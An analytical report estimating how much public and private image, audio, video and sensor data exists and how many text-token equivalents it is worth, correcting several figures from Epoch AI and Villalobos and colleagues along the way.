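Instagram alone could have more images than the rest of the web. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2022 figure of 66,000 Instagram posts per minute and convert it to about 100 million a year. The yearly figure must be a slip, because 66,000 a minute is about 95 million a day, or 35 billion a year. Ten years at that rate would give 350 billion posts. Some posts are videos or belong to private accounts, which lowers the number of public images, while albums with several pictures raise it.

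Stock libraries add much less to the total. A library with a billion pictures would increase the open web's count by only 1%, and crawlers already reach many of the previews. TinEye crawls stock sites and curated collections such as Flickr and NASA more often than other sites. Stock pictures may be worth more to a developer than typical web pictures because they tend to come with good descriptions and clear licences.

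### Podcasts, music and other recordings

Most online video has sound, so the largest supply of public audio is already included in the 10 to 30 trillion seconds of public video. Epoch AI therefore looked for recordings that don't duplicate a video's sound, and estimated that they total 500 billion to 1 trillion seconds.

Podcasts are the largest item. Epoch AI cites 143 million episodes in the Podcast Index, a directory of shows, averaging about 40 minutes each. That is 343 billion seconds, which Epoch AI rounds to 350 billion. Spotify's 100 million songs, at four minutes each, add 24 billion seconds, for a combined total of about 370 billion. The rest of Epoch AI's total, at least a quarter and possibly more than 60%, is an allowance for recordings it doesn't list.

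The podcast figure depends heavily on the average episode length. Elsewhere in the same analysis, Epoch AI assumes ten minutes per podcast, which would put the total for the 143 million episodes at 86 billion seconds. The 40-minute figure deserves more weight because Epoch AI gives it as an average and uses ten minutes in a rough example about transcripts. That example also contains an arithmetic error, because its inputs give 54 billion tokens of text, not the stated 2.7 billion.

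The same example uses an assumed figure of 30 million podcasts recorded in the previous year. If these are episodes and the pace has held, the directory would have reached about 190 million episodes by the end of 2025, or 450 billion seconds at 40 minutes each. Some shows also publish their episodes as video on YouTube, so part of this total duplicates video soundtracks.

An outdated song count makes little difference by comparison, since doubling Spotify's catalogue would add only 24 billion seconds. A million audiobooks at ten hours each would come to 36 billion seconds, and their text usually exists already. Open speech datasets are smaller still. Even a million hours of speech is 3.6 billion seconds, less than 1% of the podcast estimate, and researchers often take such recordings from audiobooks or online video.

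Radio is the largest unknown in the audio estimate and the only source that could change the total substantially. A thousand stations with complete thirty-year archives, like the thousand television channels in the video estimate, would hold 0.95 trillion seconds of audio, about as much as Epoch AI's upper estimate for all audio. But many stations never kept complete recordings, and no count is available of what broadcasters have put online.

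### Ranges for public images and audio

| Kind | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.1 trillion | 0.5 trillion | The open web; the open web plus ten years of Instagram posts |
| Audio without video | 0.3 trillion seconds | 1 trillion seconds | Podcasts at half an hour each plus songs; Epoch AI's upper estimate |

The high figure for images generously counts every Instagram post as one public picture, but it leaves out Facebook and the Chinese platforms. A count of public posts on any of these platforms could change the high figure considerably. Podcasts, a doubled song catalogue and a million audiobooks add up to only about 0.54 trillion seconds of audio. Supplying the rest of 1 trillion seconds would take the equivalent of complete thirty-year archives from nearly 500 stations.

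Epoch AI's central estimate of visual data was 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Counting only public images cuts that total by almost half, and images then make up at most 5% of it. Public audio has only 1% to 10% as many seconds as public video, so any large expansion of the public data supply has to come mainly from video.

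## How much private video and sensor data exists

Private recordings far exceed the 10 to 30 trillion seconds of video on public platforms, but most are deleted within weeks. An estimate should distinguish how much all existing cameras could record if they ran continuously, how much they do record, and how much of that is still stored, which is the only part a developer could train on.

### What cameras could record

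Villalobos and colleagues calculated an upper bound on the amount of video from the number of image sensors, the light-sensitive chips in digital cameras. Manufacturers made about 7 billion of them in 2020. If 7 billion sensors recorded continuously for a year (31.5 million seconds), they would produce about 2 × 10¹⁷ seconds of video. Villalobos and colleagues put this at 1,000 times the video on the web, which they estimated from YouTube's share of web traffic. If the web instead holds 10 to 30 trillion seconds of video, the bound is 7,000 to 20,000 times that amount.

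Manufacturers shipped 7 billion compact camera modules (a sensor with its lens and housing) in 2024, according to *Camera modules reimagined* by the market research firm Yole Group. Most cameras last longer than a year. If each works for four years, about 28 billion are in use at a time, and they could record nearly 9 × 10¹⁷ seconds of video a year if they ran continuously. Yole Group expects shipments to pass 8.6 billion by 2030, or growth of only 3% to 4% a year.

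Nearly all of these cameras are off at any moment. Phones and other consumer devices accounted for about 96% of the modules shipped in 2024. Phones alone accounted for 4.4 billion sensors, or 3.7 per phone, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Smartphone CIS Shipments Climb 2% YoY in 2024* (2025). That implies about 1.2 billion phones, and people usually film with one lens at a time. Even so, if each of those phones filmed for one minute a day, they would record 26 trillion seconds of video a year, close to the high estimate for all public video.

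Storage would also run out long before recordings reached the bound. At one megabit per second, a low rate for video, 2.2 × 10¹⁷ seconds would take up about 27 billion terabytes. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2018 estimate of 33 billion terabytes for all data created, captured or copied worldwide in a year. Recording everything from one year's sensors would have taken more than 80% of that total.

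### Security cameras

Security cameras come closest to recording all the time. Biometric Update's *Surveillance cameras to reach 1 billion by 2021* reports a forecast by the research firm IHS Markit that the world total would rise from 770 million to a billion, with just over half in China. Biometric Update elsewhere describes these cameras as professionally installed, so the count presumably excludes many that people install at home themselves. ABI Research's *New Advancements in AI and Edge Computing Energize Commercial Video Surveillance Market* (2023) forecasts 1.2 billion cameras in 2030. Either growth has slowed sharply or the two firms count different things. Both figures are forecasts, but a billion is a reasonable round estimate.

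A billion cameras recording continuously would produce 3.2 × 10¹⁶ seconds a year, at least a thousand times the stock of public video. Most owners then record over it. The amount in existence at any moment is

$$S = n \times f \times T$$

where n is the number of cameras, f is the share of the time they record, and T is how long the owners keep the footage.

Published retention rules mostly fall between a few days and a month. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advises in *Video devices & data protection* (2026) that a few days are often enough, because owners generally discover damage within one or two, and it recommends automatic deletion. Under the full guidelines, as quoted by datenrecht.ch, longer retention needs a stronger justification, especially beyond 72 hours. EU data protection law doesn't apply to purely household recording,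 so this limit doesn't cover a camera that films only the inside of its owner's home.

Elsewhere, operators commonly keep footage for a month. Chinese State Council regulations on public security video, which took effect on 1 April 2025, require operators to keep footage for at least 30 days. In England, North Lincolnshire Council's *Keeping CCTV footage* gives a maximum of 31 days for street cameras and 7 to 28 days for cameras in council buildings. The University of Oregon's *Public Safety Camera System* schedule sets a minimum of 30 days, after which staff purge the recordings. These are individual examples rather than a survey, but China's rule matters more than the others because China has so many cameras.

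If a billion cameras record continuously and their owners keep 30 days of footage, the world holds 2,600 trillion seconds of security video. If the cameras record only a tenth of the time, such as when something moves, and the owners keep three days, it holds 26 trillion. The true amount could be anywhere in this hundredfold range, but even the low end is about as large as the high estimate for public video, so security footage is a large source despite deletion. The stock barely grows, however, because owners delete old recordings as fast as new ones arrive, and a developer would have to copy the footage from a vast number of separate systems within days or weeks of recording.

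Owners keep some clips much longer, and these tend to show unusual events. The University of Missouri System tells staff to extract any footage that may affect an investigation before destroying the rest. Deep Sentinel, a security company whose guards intervene through customers' cameras, deletes ordinary video after 32 days but keeps videos of interventions indefinitely, according to its support page *Video Storage*. If owners worldwide saved one hour per camera per year, they would add 3.6 trillion seconds of video a year, more than either YouTube or TikTok adds. No published count shows how much they actually save, which could be only a few seconds per camera.

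A month of video from a fixed security camera contains far less information than a month of assorted YouTube uploads, because it repeats scenes such as an empty corridor at night. Deduplication would remove much more of the security footage, so duration is a poor measure for comparing the two.

### Vehicle fleets

Yole Group counts more than 250 million camera modules shipped for vehicles in 2024, the fastest-growing part of the market. Many save no video, because a reversing camera may only show its picture to the driver and a driver-assistance system can discard each frame after analysing it. If every camera did record for an hour a day, one year's shipments could produce about 330 trillion seconds of video annually.

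Carmakers that develop self-driving software often quote the distance their fleets have covered, which is easy to convert into an amount of video. Suppose a manufacturer has 5 million cars with eight cameras each, and each car travels 15,000 kilometres a year at an average of 40 kilometres an hour. In a year, the fleet covers 75 billion kilometres and its cameras run for a combined 54 trillion seconds, two to five times the public stock.

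Uploading all of this would be expensive. At one megabit per second per camera, each car would send about 1.35 terabytes a year, and the fleet would send nearly 7 million terabytes. A manufacturer can instead have its cars send short clips of the situations its engineers want, such as hard braking or an unusual junction. One minute a week from all eight cameras comes to 0.12 trillion seconds of video a year across the fleet, less than 1/400 of the footage the cameras capture.

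The fleet size and speed are assumptions, but the gap between distance driven and footage uploaded doesn't depend much on either. The number of kilometres driven is therefore almost useless for estimating the size of a manufacturer's archive. The number of hours uploaded would be far more informative, though it would still overstate the variety of the data, since eight cameras on one car film overlapping views of the same street.

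Test vehicles keep a larger share of what they record, but there are far fewer of them. A thousand test cars with ten cameras each, driving ten hours a day for 300 days, would produce 0.11 trillion camera-seconds a year. Test cars often also carry lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Lidar data takes up a lot of disk space but has no obvious equivalent in seconds of video, so adding its terabytes to a video total would be misleading.

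### Accounts, calls, games and wearable cameras

Cloud accounts are probably the largest private archive that people keep on purpose. Google Photos holds 9 trillion photos and videos, but Google doesn't say how many are videos. If 5% are videos averaging 20 seconds, the service holds 9 trillion seconds of video. If 10% are videos averaging 30 seconds, it holds 27 trillion. One company's photo service could contain about as much footage as all the public platforms together, and unlike security video, this footage accumulates from year to year.

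Some of the archive duplicates public video, because people post clips that they also keep in their accounts. It also contains multiple copies of the same clip, saved by everyone in a family group. These duplicates don't change the estimate's order of magnitude unless they make up most of the archive. The share of items that are videos is a much bigger uncertainty, which Google could resolve by publishing the figure.

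For another kind of recording to matter, it would need to total around ten trillion seconds, or 2.8 billion hours, which is about the low estimate for public video.

Video calls could reach that amount in a year if people saved 7.6 million hours of recordings every day. People certainly spend far more time than that on calls, but a call normally isn't recorded unless someone chooses to record it. Businesses also delete meeting recordings to save space or follow their retention rules. The time people spend on calls is therefore a poor guide to how much recorded video is stored.

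Game recordings are harder to define. YouTube's total already includes the gameplay videos that players post there. Some games also save a match as a list of moves and positions, from which the program can redraw the whole match. A developer can render hours of video from one small file, using any camera angle, so the number of seconds depends on how much they choose to render, and the footage is closer to synthetic data than to a recording. The players' decisions and button presses make up much less data, but they may be more valuable to a developer building software that acts on a screen, because ordinary video rarely records what the person filming was trying to do.

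Wearable cameras are a small source at present. The University of Missouri's 30-day minimum for keeping footage also applies to body cameras. At that minimum, a million body cameras each filming three hours a day would account for 0.3 trillion seconds of stored footage. Camera glasses could add more if people wear them routinely. Ten million pairs filming ten minutes a day would produce 2.2 trillion seconds a year, about as much as TikTok users post. Yole Group reports that shipments of cameras for wearables, drones and smart-home devices were flat or slightly down in 2024, though shipments for mixed-reality headsets were rising strongly.

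### Checking the voice-message figure

Epoch AI wrote that private datasets probably hold more data than public ones, and gave WhatsApp as an example. It said WhatsApp receives 7 billion voice notes per year, which amount to 100 billion to 1 trillion seconds of speech, or 1 to 10 trillion over ten years.

WhatsApp (2022) announced on 30 March 2022 that its users sent an average of 7 billion voice messages every day, and Meta's *New Voice Message Features on WhatsApp* (2022) also gives this as a daily figure. Epoch AI treats it as a yearly figure, so its total is 365 times too low if its assumptions about length are right. Those assumptions imply an average of 14 to 143 seconds per message.

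| | Epoch AI's yearly reading | WhatsApp's daily figure |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per year | 7 billion | 2.6 trillion |
| Seconds of speech per year | 0.1 to 1 trillion | 37 to 365 trillion |
| Seconds over ten years at that rate | 1 to 10 trillion | 365 to 3,650 trillion |

The daily figure also fits better with the total number of messages sent. Villalobos and colleagues cite 100 billion messages a day across Meta's apps in 2020. Seven billion voice messages a day would be about 7% of that, which is believable for a popular feature. Seven billion a year would be only about 19 million a day, or about one message in 5,000.

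The ten-year totals in the right-hand column are probably too high, because WhatsApp introduced voice messages in 2013 and their use presumably grew gradually to the 2022 level. The upper figure also requires an average message of well over two minutes. But the correction holds even if messages average only ten seconds, since users would still record 26 trillion seconds in a year, compared with at most 1 trillion seconds of public audio outside video.

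No developer can collect this speech, however, because WhatsApp encrypts it end to end. The sender's phone scrambles each message and only the recipients' devices can unscramble it, so WhatsApp can't listen to the messages its servers pass on. Copies remain on users' phones and in some backups until users delete them. A company could ask users to donate messages or could train a small model on the phone itself, but it has no central archive of speech for a large training run.

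The mistake doesn't affect Epoch AI's published estimate of the usable supply, 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion effective tokens, either, because Epoch AI excluded personal correspondence, recordings of device activity and scientific data from that calculation. The corrected figure does make Epoch AI's remark about private data much stronger.

### Satellites and scientific instruments

The Earth's fixed land area, about 150 million square kilometres, limits the size of satellite archives. One complete pass over the land at ten metres per pixel contains 1.5 trillion pixels, enough for 23 million images of 256 by 256 pixels. A pass every five days for ten years gives 17 billion images, a sixth of the roughly 100 billion that crawlers can reach on the open web. A daily pass at three metres per pixel would give 900 billion over the same period.

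Most of the land looks much the same from one day to the next, and clouds hide part of it, so these numbers overstate how much new information each pass adds. Such an archive is one detailed picture of the planet plus a record of what changed, which is useful for monitoring crops or floods.

Other scientific instruments produce more data, but its volume is even less informative. Villalobos and colleagues estimate 10¹⁸ tokens for astronomy and genomics by directly converting several million terabytes at about four bytes per token; four million terabytes would give exactly 10¹⁸. They also cite a 2015 forecast of 2 to 40 million terabytes of genomic data a year by 2025, or 5 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ tokens. The 10¹⁸ figure is therefore closer to one year's output than to an accumulated archive.

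Genetic data takes up much less space when duplicate sequences are removed. At most 0.4% of the human genome varies from person to person, according to Epoch AI. A genome has about 3 billion letters, so a million people's genomes contain 3 quadrillion. Storing one genome in full and only the differences for everyone else would take at most 12 million letters per person, or about 12 trillion in total, a reduction of at least about 250-fold. Even this overstates the amount of distinct information, because many people share the same variants. Raw files from sequencing machines are more repetitive, since a machine typically reads each stretch of DNA many times to catch errors.

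Epoch AI puts all deduplicated biological sequence data, including billions of protein sequences, at tens of trillions of tokens. The drop from 10¹⁸ is only partly due to redundancy, because the two figures describe different collections. Epoch AI was describing databases that hold petabytes (thousands of terabytes), while the larger figure covers the entire output of two fields, which is millions of terabytes. Ten petabytes at four bytes per token would be 2.5 quadrillion tokens, so 25 trillion would be a hundredfold reduction, in line with the calculation for human genomes. Astronomy has no comparable estimate, but telescopes that photograph the same sky every night must also produce a lot of repetition.

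### Who could train on private recordings

Much of this depends first on who holds the data, and only then on consent and contracts. The table gives a rough amount for each source where the assumptions above allow an estimate.

| Source | Amount that exists (trillion seconds, unless stated) | Who could train on it |
|---|---|---|
| Security video | 26 to 2,600 at any moment | Owners and companies that store customers' footage, each with its own part |
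| Vehicle clips | About 0.1 a year for a fleet of 5 million cars | The manufacturer and its partners |
| Videos in Google Photos | 9 to 27 | Google, but no outside developer |
| Recorded video calls | Unknown | The customer who made the recording, and the provider if it can decrypt the file |
| Game recordings | Depends on what a developer renders | Game companies, and players with their own matches |
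| Body-camera video | 0.3 for a million cameras | Police forces and other operators |
| WhatsApp voice messages | At least 26 sent per year | Nobody centrally; users could donate their own |
| Satellite images | 0.02 to 0.9 trillion images | Anyone, for open archives; paying customers, for commercial ones |
| Genetic sequences | Tens of trillions of tokens | Anyone, for open databases; approved researchers, for many human genomes |

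Villalobos and colleagues gave three reasons for doubting that private text would be as useful as its volume suggests. Training on it would violate users' privacy, much of it is of low quality, and it is split among rival companies that are unlikely to pool it for a single training run. Split ownership is an even bigger obstacle for video. A few companies hold most private text messages, but security footage belongs to a huge number of shops, councils, employers and households, and an agreement with any one of them would provide only a tiny share of it.

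It would therefore be a mistake to add the private sources into a single total, because each developer has only its own stock, and for most developers that stock is small. A carmaker has footage of roads, a security company has footage of doorsteps and car parks, and a company that makes only chatbots may have no video archive at all. Google is the exception, since it has both the largest measured public video library and a photo service that may hold as much footage again. Using every video in the photo service would still give Google only two or three times as much video as YouTube alone, far less than the 7,000-fold or greater increase that the sensor count suggests.

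## How many text tokens an image or a second of video is worth

Comparing the 10 to 30 trillion seconds of public video with the stock of text requires converting video into an equivalent number of text tokens. Published rates range from 2 text tokens per image or second of video to more than 1,000. The conversion rate is the least certain number in the calculation, since the choice of rate can change the total 500-fold, while the count of seconds is uncertain only by a factor of three.

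Most of this spread comes from measuring different things. Some rates count the tokens a model processes for a picture, which reflects how much computation the picture requires. Others measure how far software can compress a picture before it stops looking right. A few measure how much the picture helps with a particular task, such as predicting its caption. A picture can score high on one measure and low on another, so averaging them makes little sense.

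### How a picture becomes tokens

An image tokenizer consists of an encoder, a codebook and a decoder. The encoder is a neural network that divides the picture into square patches and describes each one with a list of numbers. The tokenizer compares this description with every entry in the codebook and keeps only the position of the closest match. For a patch with description z and a codebook with entries c₁ to c_K, the token is

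$$q(z) = \arg\min_{i}\ \lVert z - c_i \rVert$$

A language model can then process these positions like words. The decoder looks up the codebook entry at each position and redraws the picture from those entries. Training adjusts the tokenizer's codebook to make the redrawn picture resemble the original.

In a conventional tokenizer, the number of tokens depends only on the size of the picture and the patches, regardless of how much detail the picture contains. A 256-by-256-pixel picture gives 256 tokens with 16-pixel patches, 1,024 with 8-pixel patches and 4,096 with 4-pixel patches.

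*An Image is Worth 32 Tokens for Reconstruction and Generation* (Yu, Weber and colleagues, 2024) describes TiTok, a tokenizer whose tokens are not tied to individual patches of the image. Its encoder takes in the patches together with 32 blank slots, and can write information from anywhere in the picture into any slot. TiTok then discards the patches and matches only the slots to the codebook. With 32 tokens, it scored 2.21 on FID, a standard measure of reconstruction quality where lower is better, compared with 2.28 for a conventional tokenizer that used 256.

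FID compares the overall statistics of the redrawn pictures with those of the originals, so a decoder can score well by inventing plausible detail. Decoders do much worse when the pictures are compared pixel by pixel. *Semantic One-Dimensional Tokenizer for Image Reconstruction and Generation* (2026) lists a signal-to-noise ratio of 15.6 decibels for the 32-token TiTok, which means a typical pixel is off by about 17% of the full brightness range. A dog in a redrawn picture may still be recognisable, but the decoder has probably invented much of the detail in its fur.

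The decoder can invent details such as fur because it has learned what photographs generally look like. Yu and colleagues found that larger networks need fewer tokens: their large model with 32 tokens matched their medium model with 64. A count of tokens per image therefore leaves out some of the information about the picture, which is stored in the tokenizer's parameters.

### Adjusting for the codebook

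Tokens from different codebooks aren't equivalent. Choosing one symbol out of K conveys at most log₂(K) bits, or yes-or-no answers, so a longer codebook can put more information into each token. Epoch AI assumes that a typical text tokenizer has 2¹⁶ (about 65,000) entries and converts image tokens with

$$\text{text-equivalent tokens} = n \times \frac{\log_2 K}{16}$$

where n is the number of image tokens. For TiTok, Epoch AI used 32 tokens and a codebook of 2¹¹ entries, which gives 32 × 11/16 = 22. This became its central rate for both an image and a second of video.

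The codebook size appears to be a mistake. Yu and colleagues used 1,024 entries (2¹⁰) in their preliminary experiments and 4,096 (2¹²) in the final version. The final size gives a rate of 24, while Epoch AI's published totals use 22, but the difference is trivial compared with the other uncertainties.

The top of Epoch AI's range comes from MAGVIT-v2, an image and video tokenizer introduced in *Language Model Beats Diffusion* (2023). It represents an image as 256 tokens, each with 2¹⁸ possible values, so the formula gives 256 × 18/16 = 288, which Epoch AI rounds to 290. The encoder describes each patch with 18 numbers and the tokenizer keeps only their signs, so each token is 18 bits and there is no codebook to search.

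MAGVIT-v2 also shows why the adjustment is necessary. To make the symbols easier to predict, the researchers had their image-generating model predict each one as two halves, each chosen from a list of 512 (2⁹). Counting each half as a token gives 512 tokens for the same picture instead of 256, but the formula gives 288 text tokens either way.

| Tokenizer, for a 256 × 256 image | Tokens | Codebook entries | Text-equivalent tokens |
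|---|---|---|---|
| TiTok, smallest version (2024) | 32 | 2¹² | 24 |
| MaskGIT's tokenizer (2022) | 256 | 2¹⁰ | 160 |
| MAGVIT-v2 (2023) | 256 | 2¹⁸ | 288 |
| SemTok (2026) | 256 | 2³² | 512 |
| ViT-VQGAN (2021) | 1,024 | 2¹³ | 832 |

Epoch AI expected the number of tokens per image to fall as tokenizers became more efficient. SemTok, the tokenizer from the 2026 paper, instead uses 8,192 bits per image, 21 times as many as TiTok, and reduces the typical pixel error from 17% to about 7%. This is a single example, but it suggests that 22 tokens capture only a rough likeness and that developers who want a better one will need more.

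The 512 for SemTok is best read as an upper limit, because the formula assumes that a tokenizer uses all its symbols equally often. *Open-MAGVIT2* (2024), an open-source version of MAGVIT-v2, reports that all of its 2¹⁸ symbols were used, though some may have been much more common than others. A similar check on SemTok would need far more images than ImageNet, the dataset behind most of these results, because ImageNet's training images supply only about 330 million tokens and SemTok has 4.3 billion possible symbols.

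The text side of the formula also has problems. *Language Model Beats Diffusion* gives the size of natural-language vocabularies as over 200,000 entries, or 17.6 bits per token. Using 17.6 bits lowers MAGVIT-v2's rate to about 262 and, by coincidence, returns the corrected TiTok rate to 22.

A bigger problem is that a text token can hold 16 bits, but English text carries far fewer because much of any sentence is predictable from what came before. In the Chinchilla study's fitted formula, even an ideal predictor would have an error of about 2.4 bits per token. At that rate, TiTok's 384 bits per image would be worth about 160 text tokens, and MAGVIT-v2's 4,608 bits about 1,900.

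These figures are too high because they count text at its real information content but images at the most their tokens could carry, even though neighbouring patches help predict one another, as neighbouring words do. A fair comparison would measure how unpredictable both kinds of token are to a well-trained model, which neither of the main estimates did. The codebook formula is a reasonable way to put image tokenizers on a common scale, but its conversion into text could easily be off several-fold.

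### The evidence for 2 to 290

The bottom of Epoch AI's range comes from Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. By Epoch AI's account, they found that a picture of 32 by 32 pixels was worth two to three words, or two to four tokens. They trained models on images together with their captions and calculated

$$\text{Infogain} = \frac{I(\text{text},\text{image})}{L(\text{text})}$$

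The numerator is the information the caption and image share, and the denominator is the model's loss on the caption. The ratio is always below one because an image can't provide more information about a caption than the caption contains.

Two tokens is therefore a valid lower bound, since an image contains at least the information it shares with its caption. The bound is very weak because it is based on a 32-pixel thumbnail, which has 1/64 as many pixels as the images in the tokenizer table, and because it excludes anything in the picture unrelated to the caption. Henighan and colleagues note that a caption typically contains much less information than its image.

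Other evidence comes from the number of tokens models process. Chameleon, a Meta model that reads and generates text and images, uses 1,024 tokens for a 512-by-512-pixel image. Epoch AI treats these as 1,024 text tokens, but adjusting for the size of Chameleon's image codebook, which has 8,192 entries, would reduce them to 832. Epoch AI called Chameleon the most straightforward application but left it out of the range because its other evidence suggested lower values.

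In June 2024, OpenAI charged 255 text tokens for GPT-4o to process an image of the same size. That is under 290, but a price reflects computing costs and commercial decisions, so it is weak evidence of how much information an image contains. The charge can also be arbitrary. In 2025, Google's documentation for its Gemini models gave about 300 tokens per second of video at the standard setting (258 for one frame, 32 for the sound, and some overhead) and about 100 for the same footage at low resolution.

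The codebook formula doesn't apply to many of these models. Yu and colleagues point out that multimodal language models often use an encoder called CLIP, whose output captures what a picture shows but not enough to redraw its layout and details. Encoders like this usually output lists of continuous numbers instead of codebook symbols, so there is no K to put into the formula.

Villalobos and colleagues used a rate of 30 tokens per image, the geometric mean of about three tokens, from Henighan and colleagues, and the hundreds that image encoders typically use. The geometric mean of Epoch AI's 2 and 290 is 24, close to its central rate of 22. The agreement between the 22 and the 30 is weak evidence for a value in the 20 to 30 range, because neither comes from an experiment that measured how many text tokens an image is worth to a language model. The 22 is the length of TiTok's output after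 the codebook adjustment, and the 30 averages two numbers that measure different things.

### Why a second of video is hard to price

Epoch AI uses the same range of tokens for a second of video as for an image. It based the lower end on speech, using the bottom of its estimate of 2 to 10 words a second. For the upper end, it reused the 290 tokens of a single image, which it called a generous upper bound.

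Epoch AI supported this bound with file sizes. A typical high-resolution photograph takes up 2 megabytes, and an hour of high-definition video takes up about 1 gigabyte, or 0.28 megabytes a second (Epoch AI gives 0.2). Epoch AI concluded that a second of video contains less information than ten images, but by these figures it takes up only about a seventh as much space as one photograph. Taken literally, this ratio would reduce the central rate for video from 22 tokens a second to about 3.

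File sizes are only a rough guide. A photograph usually has many more pixels than a video frame, and Villalobos and colleagues note that storage size can vary by orders of magnitude depending on the compression. Still, the comparison suggests that successive frames have so much in common that a second of footage may add less than a new photograph would.

Video tokenizers lead to the opposite conclusion. MAGVIT-v2 uses 256 tokens for the first frame of a clip and another 256 for every four frames after that. A 17-frame clip at 128 by 128 pixels takes 1,280 tokens, compared with 4,352 if it encoded every frame separately. At 24 frames a second, MAGVIT-v2 would use about 1,500 tokens a second, or 1,700 after the codebook adjustment. That is six times Epoch AI's upper bound, even though the resolution is far below that of any video site.

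A more faithful copy is worth even more text tokens. Raters in a 16-person test preferred MAGVIT-v2's compressed videos to those from two standard video formats at similar bit rates. One comparison in the same study, at 640 by 360 pixels, used 0.0384 bits per pixel. At 24 frames a second, this is about 210,000 bits, or 13,000 text tokens by the formula, for every second of video.

The figure of 290 tokens a second is an upper bound only for a model that processes one small still per second and none of the motion in between. At 1,700 tokens a second, 10 trillion seconds of video would come to 17 quadrillion tokens, over 30 times the raw text on the indexed web. The same video would come to 220 trillion tokens at 22 a second.

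Compressed size can't be used to decide which estimate is right, because the size depends on how good a copy someone wants. Experiments with the image tokenizer TiTok suggest that a better copy isn't always better for learning. Yu and colleagues tested how well a simple classifier could identify what a picture showed from the tokenizer's output, and its accuracy rose as the number of tokens fell. Models trained to generate images also did better with 32 tokens than with 256, even though the 32-token reconstructions were worse. Using fewer tokens seems to make the tokenizer keep the objects and drop the texture.

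The number of tokens processed does affect the computing bill. A model that reads a still image as 1,024 tokens uses as much computation on it as on 1,024 tokens of prose, even if it learns only as much as it would from 22. Training on a large archive could therefore occupy a developer's chips for years, with the model learning less than it would have from the text the archive replaced. The useful rate for estimating how long training data will last, measured in text, is the number of text tokens from which a model would learn as much as it does from the image or second of video, and this is the hardest rate to measure.

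### LeCun's comparison with a child

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known argument that vision supplies far more data than text. In a March 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he compared the text used to train a language model with the visual data a four-year-old has taken in. The model trains on about 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second. That makes roughly 10¹⁵ bytes, 50 times as much as the model's text.

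LeCun wanted to show that a system trained only on text misses most of what people learn about the physical world. His numbers also imply an exchange rate, though he wasn't proposing one. At two bytes per token, 20 megabytes a second is equivalent to 10 million text tokens a second. Under Epoch AI's range, the child's 58 million waking seconds would instead be worth between 0.1 and 17 billion tokens, at most 1/600 of the language model's training data.

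The comparison depends heavily on its assumptions. In later talks, LeCun assumed about one byte a second for each of the 2 million optic nerve fibres, a tenth of the earlier flow. He also updated the language model's training data to 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each. With these figures, the child had received about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes and the model 0.9 × 10¹⁴, whereas the earlier estimate had put the child ahead 50-fold.

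The usual reply is that visual bytes are highly redundant. A child who looks at the same kitchen for an hour receives billions of bytes but learns little more than a few glances would have taught. Image tokenizers give some idea of how redundant images are. An uncompressed colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels takes up 196,608 bytes, while TiTok's 32 tokens take up 48 bytes, about 1/4,000 as much, and MAGVIT-v2's 256 tokens take up 576 bytes, about 1/340 as much. Yu and colleagues also mention a training method that hides 75% of each picture without harming the results, whereas methods for text usually hide about 15%.

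Dividing the child's 10¹⁵ bytes by 340 would leave about 3 × 10¹² bytes, less than a sixth of the text in LeCun's original comparison. This overcorrects, because the retina compresses the image before it reaches the optic nerve and text can be compressed too. Still, a plausible allowance for redundancy is enough to remove the child's 50-fold lead over the text.

LeCun replies that a learning system needs redundancy. A model that learns by predicting missing parts of its data can only succeed if the other parts contain clues, and perfectly compressed data would look like random noise. He is right, but a redundant byte isn't necessarily worth as much as a byte of text. For example, an hour of video of a still kitchen is highly redundant but gives a model very little new to learn.

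How many text tokens a second of video is worth also depends on what the model is for. Children born blind learn to talk and reason, so most visual input can't be essential to either, but it might well be essential to a robot that has to load a dishwasher. The same second of video could be worth 3 tokens to a chatbot and thousands to the robot, which is a good reason to distrust any single conversion rate.

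### What the words are worth

The spoken words in a video can be counted directly as text tokens, since speech-recognition software can transcribe them. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that these words may hold the overwhelming majority of the useful information in video. People speak at 100 to 160 words a minute, or about 2 to 3.3 tokens a second, and Villalobos and colleagues put the upper limit for speech at 4 to 5 tokens a second.

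At 2 to 5 tokens a second, transcribing 10 trillion seconds of video would give at most 20T to 50T tokens of text, assuming somebody talks through every second. The actual total would be lower because videos also contain silence, music, game sounds and traffic noise. Short clips often reuse the same songs, so their transcripts would repeat the same lyrics. If people talk for half of the running time, the total is 10T to 25T tokens, or 30T to 75T for the high estimate of 30 trillion seconds.

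Transcripts would add modestly to Epoch AI's effective text stock of 300T tokens. They are also the firmest part of the case for video, because language models already learn from this kind of text. They could be worth more than their volume suggests if they contain things that people explain aloud but rarely write down, though a token count doesn't measure that.

Transcribing podcasts would add little to the stock of text. At three tokens a second, the 30 million podcasts in Epoch AI's example would yield 54 billion tokens after correcting its arithmetic, or 216 billion if they last 40 minutes each. Even the larger figure is less than a thousandth of the text stock. All 143 million episodes in the Podcast Index would yield about 1 trillion tokens. All public audio outside video, which totals between 0.3 and 1 trillion seconds, would yield 1 to 3 trillion.

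The sound of speech takes up many more bits a second than the words. Epoch AI notes that neural audio encoders can store sound at under 1,500 bits a second, with quality comparable to standard formats that use far more. At 16 bits per text token, that is just under 94 tokens a second, about 30 times the rate for a transcript. The extra bits record the speaker's voice, intonation, background noise and other details. Developers of voice assistants need these, but they probably add much less to a model's general knowledge than the words do.

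At 94 tokens per second, public audio outside video would be worth up to 28T to 94T tokens. But Epoch AI's central rate for video is 22 tokens per second, and it is hard to believe that a second of sound contains four times as much information as a second of moving pictures. More likely, the audio rate is the number of tokens needed for a faithful copy, while the video rate is the number needed for a rough one.

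### The totals at four rates

Images add far fewer tokens than video at any of these rates. The 0.1 to 0.5 trillion public images would be worth 2T to 11T tokens at 22 tokens each, and 29T to 145T at 290. Epoch AI's central estimate of about 400T tokens for visual data includes 220T for images, because Epoch AI counted 10 trillion images, most of them in private storage.

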